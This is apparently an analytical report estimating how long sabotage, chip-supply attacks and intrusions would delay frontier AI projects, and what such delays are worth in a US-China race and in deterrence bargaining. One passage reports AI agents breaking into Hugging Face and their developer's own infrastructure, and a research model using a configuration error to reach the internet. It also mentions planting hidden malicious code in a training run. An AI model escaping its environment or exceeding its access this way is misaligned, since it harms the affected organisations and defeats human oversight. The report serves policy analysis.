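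The type of attack explains the rest. If an early supply attack delays the country by about five years, nearly ten times as long as destroying its installed compute once, then the single strike delays it by a little over six months at most. The fixed-rate arithmetic put that maximum at just under five months.

The delay in the strike model therefore depends on when the attack happens, whether it stops the replacement of chips, and how the government responds. An attack that comes late enough to follow clear evidence of a rival's progress causes one of the shorter delays. An estimate of one to five years is too long for a single strike on installed chips at that stage, and the other simulated cases produced delays of at most three years.

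### If nobody pays for rebuilding

The strike model assumes that the defender keeps building data centers on its original schedule, whatever the cost. The author acknowledges that an attack would probably scare off private investors and insurers. The government might decide that data centers important enough to be attacked are worth funding, but the simulation simply assumes that it would.

The delay from a single strike depends heavily on how many of the planned new chips still arrive. If only half of them arrive after the loss of 90 percent of installed compute, the delay for a level one year away rises from 1.6 months to 4.8 months. For a level two years away, it rises from about half a month to 4.1 months.

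The investors' reaction could delay the project more than the destruction. If no chips were destroyed but deliveries fell by half, a level two years away would be reached about 3.4 months late. That is six times the delay from losing 90 percent of the installed chips with deliveries on schedule. A much smaller attack, or perhaps a credible threat of one, could have the same effect if it made data centers uninsurable.

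But an attack could also lead investors to build more, because a chip shortage raises the price of computing power and makes new data centers more profitable in places that seem safe, including other countries. Nobody has evidence on which response would be stronger after an attack on AI infrastructure. So the strike model's results for one-time destruction are best read as the delay for a government that will pay any price to stay on schedule.

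### If research grows differently

The other large assumption is how fast algorithms improve. The author says that states cannot hold back superintelligence indefinitely if progress follows an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve the methods for building AI faster and faster. If algorithms improved 30-fold a year instead of threefold, and the attack did not slow them, permanently losing 90 percent of compute would delay the project by about six months instead of 12.6.

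The attack would slow them, though. The strike model accounts for this, but the size of the effect depends on poorly measured quantities, such as how much research slows when it loses compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a threshold beyond which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or people. Sustained destruction could delay the defender for longer than the simulation suggests if it began before progress passed that threshold.

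The author also assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements help large runs much more than small ones. If so, a country reduced to a hundredth of its planned compute would lose some of the benefit of its algorithms as well as its chips, and the strike model would understate the delay. This would make little difference after a single strike if the country rebuilt quickly, because it would soon be training at large scale again.

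A defender would fall further behind than the simulation indicates if it couldn't pay for rebuilding, couldn't centralize its chips quickly, or depended on methods that need large clusters. It would recover sooner if it found methods suited to small clusters or had stored spare chips before the attack. The simulation's ranking of the attacks is more reliable than the number of years it gives for each, because a simple calculation with constant growth rates also shows that destroying installed chips once achieves little unless something prevents their replacement.

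## What pauses and chip shortages have shown

Nobody has publicly documented a case of sabotage stopping a frontier training run, let alone measured how long it delayed the model. A victim of covert tampering might never have noticed it or might have kept it secret. We can therefore check the formulas and simulations only against other kinds of interruptions. AI companies paused some of their own training in 2026, the United States has restricted China's supply of chips for years, and some older technologies stopped progressing and later resumed.

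### OpenAI stops its own training

The event most like an attack was an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI found that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and on 20 July it shut down a service that its training depended on.

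OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. The company restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

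OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the hold, Fortune (2026) reported in August. The company's researchers also kept using AI heavily. In mid-August, AI agents supplied 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labor in the research organization, according to figures Fortune (2026) quoted in September.

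OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it stopped both reinforcement learning and its own staff's use of its frontier models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws they found before restarting training.

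In both pauses, OpenAI kept its chips, its staff and, as far as anyone has reported, all its checkpoints. The kind of sabotage most like these pauses would be a power cut, except that much of the company's other work continued.

### Releases after the pauses

OpenAI launched its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after restarting the largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the paused run was for future versions of Astra, so the launch date doesn't show whether the pause delayed OpenAI's work. Astra itself was far enough along by 7 August for OpenAI to judge that it might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company may have done most or all of Astra's training before the pauses could affect it.

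Astra probably launched late, though outsiders can't calculate how late without the original schedule. The two-week pause covered some of its training, and OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release while it tested safeguards.

Releases during the September pause are just as uninformative, because developers test models after training them and before selling them. A short stoppage would therefore affect later releases, if it affected any. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* appeared on 22 September, two days after training stopped, and presented two cheaper models trained with methods similar to Astra's. GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September. OpenAI launched these three models during 11 days in which its most capable models got no reinforcement learning.

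The next two months offer a slightly better comparison. OpenAI's list of releases shows GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as its new frontier model for the hardest projects. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* dates the earlier model families to April (GPT-5.5), July (GPT-5.6) and early September (GPT-6). The gaps were therefore roughly three months from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, two months from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, and two and a half months from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

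The restart formula gives a rough idea of how large a delay to look for. If the largest run was due to start on 20 July, OpenAI held it for 39 days. If the chips stayed the same and algorithms improved threefold a year, training would have become about 12 percent faster in that time. A four-week run, about as long as Reflection's reinforcement learning for Beam, would therefore have taken three days less, making the effective delay about five weeks. If the run was still under way on 20 September, the second pause would have raised the effective delay to between six and seven weeks.

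A delay of five to seven weeks could easily go unnoticed when the gaps between releases range from two to three months. The version numbers don't mark equal steps in capability, and OpenAI has not said which model the held run was meant to produce. The release dates are consistent with the formula, but equally consistent with almost no delay.

In late September, between the two Astra releases, OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within what users had authorized it to do, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Since the problem was the model's behavior, the nearly two months until GPT-6.2 Astra can't be attributed to lost training time. They do show that a developer can abandon one model and deliver a successor fairly soon. But OpenAI still had the abandoned model and may have learned from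 it or built on it, which a project that lost its model to sabotage could not do.

### The cost of a security scare

The pauses are better evidence of how a victim reacts to an intrusion. OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nearly a month after the first shutdown, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

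The time lost to the investigation mattered more to OpenAI than the money spent on computation, because the company would not resume many jobs until it trusted the systems they ran on. Experts told Fortune the computation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

If a state broke into a rival's training cluster and the rival stopped training to search for damage, the state might therefore gain several weeks without destroying anything. It might gain less if the rival feared losing a race and kept training during the search. OpenAI stopped partly because it worried about what its own models would do, and a project worried mainly about foreign spies could decide to keep training.

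Some of the delay is permanent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the models it watches. If a project had to monitor everything it ran, the same chips would do about 17 percent less work. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, as in the arithmetic for attacks on a country, that would delay each later capability level by about a month. The actual delay must be shorter, since the monitoring covers only part of what OpenAI's chips do.

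Anthropic also paused some of its training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026. That is an even weaker test, because a developer that pauses some environments can keep training its models in the others.

### How far behind China should be

Export controls provide evidence about the effects of a long chip shortage. The United States sharply cut exports of its advanced AI chips to China in 2023, and Chinese developers have worked with less computing power than American ones since then. They kept their staff, existing chips and access to published research.

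They also kept buying American chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025. Nearly three-fifths would be weaker versions of American designs that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and the rest would come from the Chinese company Huawei. The controls have thus been far milder than the simulated attack on supply, which removed more than 90 percent of new compute.

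Estimates of China's deficit depend on whether they count chips or computing power. Harithas projected 14.3 million chips for the United States, about three times China's number, but the American chips are also more powerful, so the gap in computing power is wider. Astral Codex Ten estimates a tenfold gap in total computing power. It also cites projections by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026.

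The table's last column shows how far behind China would be if both countries' effective compute grew ninefold a year and both used the same algorithms. For compute added in 2026, it shows the lag China would eventually have if the ratio lasted.

| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025, without smuggled ones | 3.1x | 6 months |
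| Astral Codex Ten | Total computing power | 10x | 13 months |
| Institute for Progress | Compute added in 2026, with smuggling | 10x | 13 months |
| Institute for Progress | Compute added in 2026, without smuggling | 31x | 19 months |

The measured lags are at the short end of this range or below it. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks that same year. By the same arithmetic, these lags correspond to a deficit of only two- to fourfold. If the true deficit is tenfold, something has shortened the lag by about six to nine months.

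### What shortens the lag

Chinese developers' use of published work can't explain this shortfall, because the implied lags already assume that they have the same algorithms as American developers. But if China's algorithms had improved only as fast as its own compute for experiments allowed, a tenfold compute deficit would imply a lag of about 25 months. Access to other people's methods may therefore shorten the lag by a year.

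Distillation could explain much of the remainder. To trail by four to seven months with a tenth of the leaders' compute, Chinese developers would have to train models of a given quality with about a fifth to a third of the compute the leaders needed. Savings that large seem plausible because the compute needed to catch up appears to fall quickly. But nobody has published a reliable measure of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models.

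Smuggling also triples the compute China adds in a year in the Institute for Progress's projections, and three times as much compute is worth six months. Harithas left out smuggled chips and the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent through intermediaries. However, Astral Codex Ten's tenfold figure may already include smuggled chips. If it does, smuggling helps explain why the deficit is only tenfold, but not why China is less than a year behind.

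The case that Chinese developers are more efficient is weaker. Astral Codex Ten argues that neither DeepSeek's models nor Kimi K2, from another Chinese developer, provides strong evidence of this, and that most claims of greater efficiency came from miscounting chips. The article favors tighter export controls, so it is not a neutral source. But its account fits how quickly methods spread between the two countries, which would make any efficiency advantage hard to keep.

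A better explanation may be that national totals are the wrong comparison. Harithas argued that China only needs to concentrate enough computing power for one developer to keep up, whereas several American companies share their country's chips. He thought China could already assemble clusters of 100,000 chips, as large as the biggest American training clusters of the time. The best-equipped Chinese developer could then have a much smaller shortage of computing power than the country as a whole.

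The lag may also look short partly because of how people measure it. Comparisons of released models leave out those that a leader has trained but not released. OpenAI, for example, held Astra back for weeks and never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Followers may also do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar work. Harithas, however, expects China to hide important advances, perhaps for one or two years, which would make the measured lag too long.

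These explanations overlap, and the available figures are not enough to estimate how much each contributed. Distillation, extra chips and the concentration of compute could together explain the whole difference, even if Chinese methods are no better.

### Why a leader might recover more slowly

Chinese developers can borrow methods and train on better models' answers because other developers are ahead of them. Their short lag therefore does not mean that an American leader could lose 90 percent of its chips and fall only four to seven months behind its original schedule.

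A sabotaged leader could do the same only after a competitor had overtaken it. If no competitor was close behind, the leader's algorithms might improve only as fast as its own experiments allowed, and permanently losing 90% of its compute could then delay it by the full 25 months.

According to Astral Codex Ten's account of China's strategy, smuggled chips and stolen American advances keep China one or two years behind instead of four or five. These figures are a commentator's summary of what Chinese planners expect, and both are longer than the lags that Epoch AI and the UK institute measured.

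Chinese developers also had time to prepare. They stockpiled American chips before the controls, and have since had years to find suppliers, adapt their software and plan models around the chips they could get. A sabotaged project would have no such warning, and would lose chips that its engineers had built their whole training system around, probably in the middle of a run.

The effective delay from chip controls is China's lag behind the United States minus the lag it would have had with unrestricted access to chips. A six-month lag therefore means a three-month delay if Chinese developers would have been three months behind anyway, and a six-month delay if they would have been level with the Americans.

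The lag may also grow. Harithas expects that by 2030 a single frontier model will need millions of chips, and that China's mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips will no longer be enough.

### Other technologies after a pause

*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, by AI Impacts, looks for historical examples of the catch-up picture. It uses "overhang" to mean the unused potential that builds up when the ingredients of a technology keep improving but something prevents people from using them. In AI, the main ingredient is chips.

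AI Impacts examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries, most of which record the cost and production of a technology over time, and from 21 case studies of record performance. It looked for steady progress, then a pause, then unusually fast growth back to the earlier trend. A case counted only if an outside event, such as a war or a ban, caused the pause and better inputs drove the recovery.

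Only the land speed record came close to returning to its old trend after a pause. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War. Drivers set a few new records from 1947, but speeds did not rise much until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause, so better inputs did drive the recovery. But speeds never quite reached the old trend, and another pause followed.

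For most of the pause, better engines existed but the people building record cars couldn't get them, because jet engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. A sabotaged project that can't buy new chips would be in the same position. Even after 1958, the recovery didn't begin for several years, perhaps because few people spent much money on fast cars.

Some other technologies also slowed and then sped up, but for reasons other than a pause. Progress in optical cables stalled before returning to its trend because the next generation needed three technical changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Progress in particle accelerators slowed as each design reached its limits and sped up when physicists found a new one. AI Impacts also considered alcohol after Prohibition but found no usable data on production costs. Commenters on *Are There Examples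 of Overhang for Other Technologies?* discussed the American navy between the world wars as another possible case. One commenter rejected it, arguing that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation and that no other great power's navy showed the same pattern.

AI Impacts concluded that AI would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause than catch up. It found only one partial catch-up in several hundred graphs, but it does not report how many of those graphs contain a pause with an outside cause. If only a handful do, partial catch-up after such a pause would not be so rare. Much of the data is also too coarse to show whether a technology made up for an interruption of a few months, which is far shorter than the 24-year stall in the land speed record.

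Some of its explanations for the lack of examples apply to sabotage better than others. One is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and the guidelines that replaced the halt a year later left research more restricted than it was before 1974. OpenAI likewise resumed training after its pauses with more monitoring and without internet access. An attack doesn't lead to such restrictions unless the victim imposes them on itself.

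AI Impacts also points out that a ban on AI would reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly. Sabotage of a single project would hardly reduce demand, because every other developer would keep buying. The suggestion that investors and talented staff leave a stalled technology is more relevant to sabotage, though staff who leave a sabotaged project might join a competitor.

AI Impacts studied whether whole technologies catch up, whereas sabotage would hit one project in a field that keeps advancing. That project could copy its competitors and buy chips that other customers had paid to improve, so it could catch up more easily than the technologies in the study. If an attack halted the supply of chips for everyone, the situation would be much more like the cases in the study, and the historical record gives little reason to expect a full recovery.

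## What a delay is worth in a race between states

A state might sabotage a rival's AI project to overtake it, or to gain time before anyone builds the system it fears. How much an effective delay helps depends on how far ahead the rival was and how much time the attacker loses by carrying out the attack.

### Delay and lead

Suppose the target of an attack would otherwise reach a dangerous capability level in month 12, and the attacker in month 18. That six-month lead is realistic. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States from 2022 to 2025, and researchers measured lags of four to seven months in 2026.

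If the target would finish in month 12 and the attacker in month 18, an attack that delays the target by three months still leaves the target first, in month 15. A nine-month delay puts the attacker first by three months. But if the target retaliates and delays the attacker by four months, the target is first again, by one month. The attacker overtakes only if the target's delay is longer than the target's original lead plus the attacker's own delay.

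| What the attack does | Target arrives | Attacker arrives | First to arrive | Time gained before anyone arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | month 12 | month 18 | target, by 6 months | none |
| Delays the target by 3 months | month 15 | month 18 | target, by 3 months | 3 months |
| Delays the target by 9 months | month 21 | month 18 | attacker, by 3 months | 6 months |
| The same, but retaliation costs the attacker 4 months | month 21 | month 22 | target, by 1 month | 9 months |
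| Halts both sides' chip supply for 20 months | month 22 | month 28 | target, by 6 months | 10 months |

The last column matters most to a state that wants time for safety work or negotiation. An attack that delays only the target gains at most six months, the length of the target's lead, because the attacker's own project reaches the dangerous level at that point. To gain more time, the attacker would have to hold back its own project as well.

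Halting the chip supply, by contrast, does not help the attacker overtake its rival, but it gains the most time before anyone's project succeeds. The table assumes that both sides depend equally on the same factories and that only algorithms improve during the halt, at the rates used earlier for attacks on a country's compute.

A late attack on a shared chip supply can even help the leader. Suppose the target is four months from the dangerous level and the attacker is ten months away. With no new chips, progress runs at half speed, so the target arrives after eight months and the attacker after 20. The target's lead doubles from six months to 12. If China attacked the American supply, it would lose chips too, and according to the paper on the strike model, a proportionate counterstrike would leave China further behind than before.

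Both sides might also sabotage each other continually. MIRI reports that in the tabletop exercises Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. If both slowed to three-quarters speed, they would arrive in months 16 and 24, and the lead would grow from six months to eight. The exercises are weak evidence, as MIRI acknowledges, but they show how mutual sabotage could delay both sides without helping the follower.

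### How much a lead matters

A three-month lead is worth a great deal if the leading state can quickly turn it into dominance, but little otherwise. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the arguments about AI sabotage, Oscar Delaney points out that there is no fixed threshold at which one side wins. The outcome depends on the gap in capabilities, and a few months' lead is a small gap if AI improves steadily.

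The gap grows if AI speeds up AI research. If research became four times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two years of progress at the old pace. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article makes this point in defense of MAIM. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also warns that superintelligence could arrive very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage, though it cites analysts who think espionage would make any such advantage short-lived.

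There are good reasons to doubt that a short lead would be decisive. Michael Mazarr, in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer a chance of total dominance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, adds that a state must still apply advanced AI to gain wealth or power from it, and may fail to do so. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports the view that a three-month lead in models can disappear if the other side puts AI to military use faster.

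The follower's shortage of chips also makes an early arrival less valuable. If it has only a tenth of the leader's compute, as Astral Codex Ten estimates for China, it can run far fewer copies of any model it builds or steals. Destroying 90 percent of the leader's chips would remove that disadvantage only briefly. If both countries had planned to triple their stocks each year and the leader's deliveries stayed on schedule, the leader would have seven times the follower's compute a year after the attack.

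By these arguments, overtaking a rival by a few months seems a poor reward for an attack while AI improves steadily. The case for attacking is stronger if automated research is about to widen the gap, but catching up is then harder too. Suppose the leader's six-month lead is worth two years of progress at the old pace, and the follower has not yet automated its own research. Stopping the leader completely for six months would then close only a quarter of the gap, so the attack would mainly keep the gap from widening.

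### Sabotaging ever shorter runs

An attacker that delays a project once may have to do it again, because the project can keep trying to train the same model. In the four-month example, training becomes almost four times as fast each year. The same run would take about a month if it began one year later, about a week if two years later, and two days if three.

Suppose the attacker needs three weeks to notice a run, decide to stop it and carry out the attack. It has plenty of time to stop a four-month run, but only about ten days to spare with a one-month run. A run started about 15 months after the original start date takes less than three weeks, so the project can finish it before the attacker is ready.

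Faster training barely reduces the harm of a successful attack, but it makes the next attack much harder to carry out in time. Suppose an attack destroys all of a project's work after three months and causes a six-month outage. The project restarts in month 9 with a run that will take 43 days, but a second attack a month later causes another six-month outage. The third run begins in month 16 and takes only 19 days, which is too short for an attacker that needs three weeks. The project finishes 12.6 months late, with 6.4 months of that delay from the first attack and 6.2 months from the second.

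An attacker might destroy data centers whenever it finds them, whether or not a run is in progress. Against such an attacker, the project could use its better methods and chips to make the run smaller instead of shorter. After a year, it could complete the same run in four months with about a quarter of the original spending on chips. After two years, a sixteenth would be enough, and a cluster that small would be easier to conceal. Mazarr recommends that the United States hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. He also doubts that either power could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

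These calculations apply to a fixed capability level. If the attacker fears whatever model comes next, the runs it has to stop may not get shorter, because developers use better methods and chips to train more capable models. Two years later, on the same budget, a model that needs 16 times the effective compute of the lost one would again take about four months to train. Epoch AI found that the longest training runs have been getting longer. Repeated sabotage could therefore keep interrupting work on the newest models even after it could no longer prevent a rival from training an older one.

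Which of these matters more depends on where the danger begins. Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully automated AI research as worth deterring. If a model can do that research once it reaches a fixed level of capability, the attacker has to keep the rival from reaching that level, and the training run required gets easier to complete every year.

Automated research would then shorten later runs even faster. If algorithms improved 30-fold a year, then a year later the original four-month run would take only three days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years, and think that is long enough for a rival to intervene. MIRI notes that others find a much faster process plausible, and thinks that a state that waits for automated research to begin leaves itself little margin for error. No one has measured how long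 this would take. Over "months to years", an attacker might get several chances to interrupt the work, or only one.

### Using the threat to bargain

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) meant MAIM as a deterrent, so the prospect of a delay can be useful even if nobody attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat will lead rivals to open their projects to inspection and agree on limits. They argue that wary states would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations, and that the ability to sabotage lets them do so.

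They also expect the threat to slow a state that refuses to bargain, because the state would have to spend money and effort protecting its project, leaving less for research. Hardening its sites and rejecting inspection would also give its rivals clearer evidence of hostile intentions. On this view, sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence.

The best argument for this position compares how a pause and an attack would change the target's lead. If both sides pause for a year, both arrive a year later and the target keeps its six-month lead. If the target refuses and an attack delays it by nine months, it falls three months behind. A target that wants to stay ahead should therefore prefer the mutual pause, even though the pause delays it longer than the attack would. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably accept limits on its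 own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents mutual deterrence as a way to slow both sides instead of speeding up one.

A demand for a one-sided pause is much less persuasive. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND that halting a project is about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage. If the attacker wants a one-year halt and an attack would cause a six-month delay, the target loses less time by continuing. MIRI similarly says a delay seems too small a penalty to deter a state that believes it is competing for lasting world dominance, but concedes that a cautious government might give way if it thought its project would probably fail.

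### Wildeford's doubts

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the threat would be strong enough to produce such a bargain. The target could promise massive retaliation, harden its data centers and make its progress hard to observe. An attacker unsure whether sabotage would work would then risk war for a delay that might be short. They point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

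They also question whether a rival would need the delay. If the lead stays at about six months and the follower can steal the leader's models, neither side may ever gain enough of an advantage to dominate the other. A comment on their article treats theft as a kind of sabotage, since it also narrows the gap. Theft appeals more than a strike to a follower that wants to catch up, because it can close the gap without the follower waiting out the target's delay, provided that the follower has enough chips to use what it steals.

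The value of any time gained for diplomacy is uncertain too. Wildeford and Delaney expect the United States and China to have trouble checking each other's compliance with a slowdown, and they think political leaders may reject a sensible settlement because it looks like giving in to blackmail. Their doubts are strongest for a sudden attack between governments with no prior agreement. If inspectors were already in place, a threat to stop violations would be easier to understand and believe.

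### The six-month threshold

Delaney later put numbers on these uncertainties, with the United States as the leader and China as the attacker. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

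Delaney describes the 25 percent as the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already requires a six-month delay, so the first two premises alone imply a 42 percent chance of one. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that such a delay happens and the United States then gives way. All three probabilities are Delaney's own judgments, not results from a model of how long an attack would stop a project.

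A six-month delay would just erase the target's lead in the example. The attacker would then finish at the same time as the target if it lost no time itself, but any successful retaliation would put the attacker behind.

An attack that disables a data center for months could cause a delay on either side of Delaney's threshold, even if the project does not try to continue elsewhere. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading AI data centers for months. If such an attack destroyed the four-month run after three months and caused a three-month outage, the effective delay would be about four months. A six-month outage would delay the run by slightly more than six months if all the work were lost, and slightly less if a checkpoint survived.

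An attacker might also delay the use of a finished model. Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden malicious code into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with military work. The model would be finished on the same date, but the United States would take longer to turn it into a military advantage. Merely making the claim would take very little effort, though the United States could investigate it and might conclude that it was a bluff.

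### When the target hardens

The strike-model paper is more pessimistic. Its simulated delays run to years in some cases, but it calls them "low quality" because an attack changes how both states use the time. The target would probably disperse its project among hardened sites under military or intelligence control, take compute away from other companies, and give priority to AI that could defeat the new threat. The attacker would also lose any chance that the eventual winner would treat it generously.

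Hardening would take time and money, which Delaney notes could help China catch up, but it would also make later attacks less effective. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become highly resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence will depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. An attacker may therefore have to take much larger risks to cause a second delay than it took to cause the first.

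This objection applies mainly to actual attacks, not to threats. Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of an attack to produce an agreement before one happens, while the target still has something to gain from leaving its project open to inspection. The strike model's author accepts that lesser threats, such as cyberattacks or economic sanctions, might still deter a rival, but says that nobody knows how well they would work. They disagree most about what happens after an attack fails to produce a settlement. Hendrycks and Khoja expect further pressure to restrain the target, whereas the strike model's author expects it to reinforce the fears that made the target race.

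### What a few months can buy

Each month that the target makes no progress gives a follower one month of its own research to catch up, which could be enough to close a small lead. A delay of a few months is worth much less to a follower with too few chips to automate its research, unless it can use that time to obtain the target's models or methods.

Safety researchers could gain more from the same months, particularly if AI helps them. If AI made safety research four times as fast, they could do two years of work in six months. But the attacked project may no longer have the chips to run its AI researchers, and a government trying to recover quickly may not spare any for safety. Researchers at other companies could continue, though in the example they would have only six extra months before the attacker reached the dangerous level.

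Delaney weighs the risk of a nuclear war against the improved chance of making superintelligence safe. Suppose a negotiated slowdown raises that chance from 50 to 60 percent, and a war would be as bad as failure. The slowdown would then justify up to about a 17 percent risk of war. If months of hurried recovery raised the chance only to 52 percent, they would justify a risk of at most about 4 percent. This calculation leaves out how much each state cares about who controls the future, which Delaney considers another major source of disagreement.

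A delay of a few months would probably help negotiators more if they were completing an agreement than if they were starting from nothing. CNAS reports that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A channel for talks is still far short of limits that each side could verify. Work on verification before a crisis would make any later delay more useful, and Delaney recommends such work whether or not one favors sabotage.

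A state with no leading AI project might value the delay differently. In one scenario proposed alongside the strike model, a third nuclear power threatens both American and Chinese projects to gain more time for negotiation. It would not care which project finished first, so an attack that delayed both equally would serve its purpose, though it would risk retaliation from both countries.

The leader could instead try to make a delay unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that if a rival expects to catch up, it needs to trust such a promise only until it does. With a steady six-month lead, that might mean roughly six months. If automated research kept widening the gap, the promise would have to last much longer, and the rival would have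 less power to punish the United States for breaking it.
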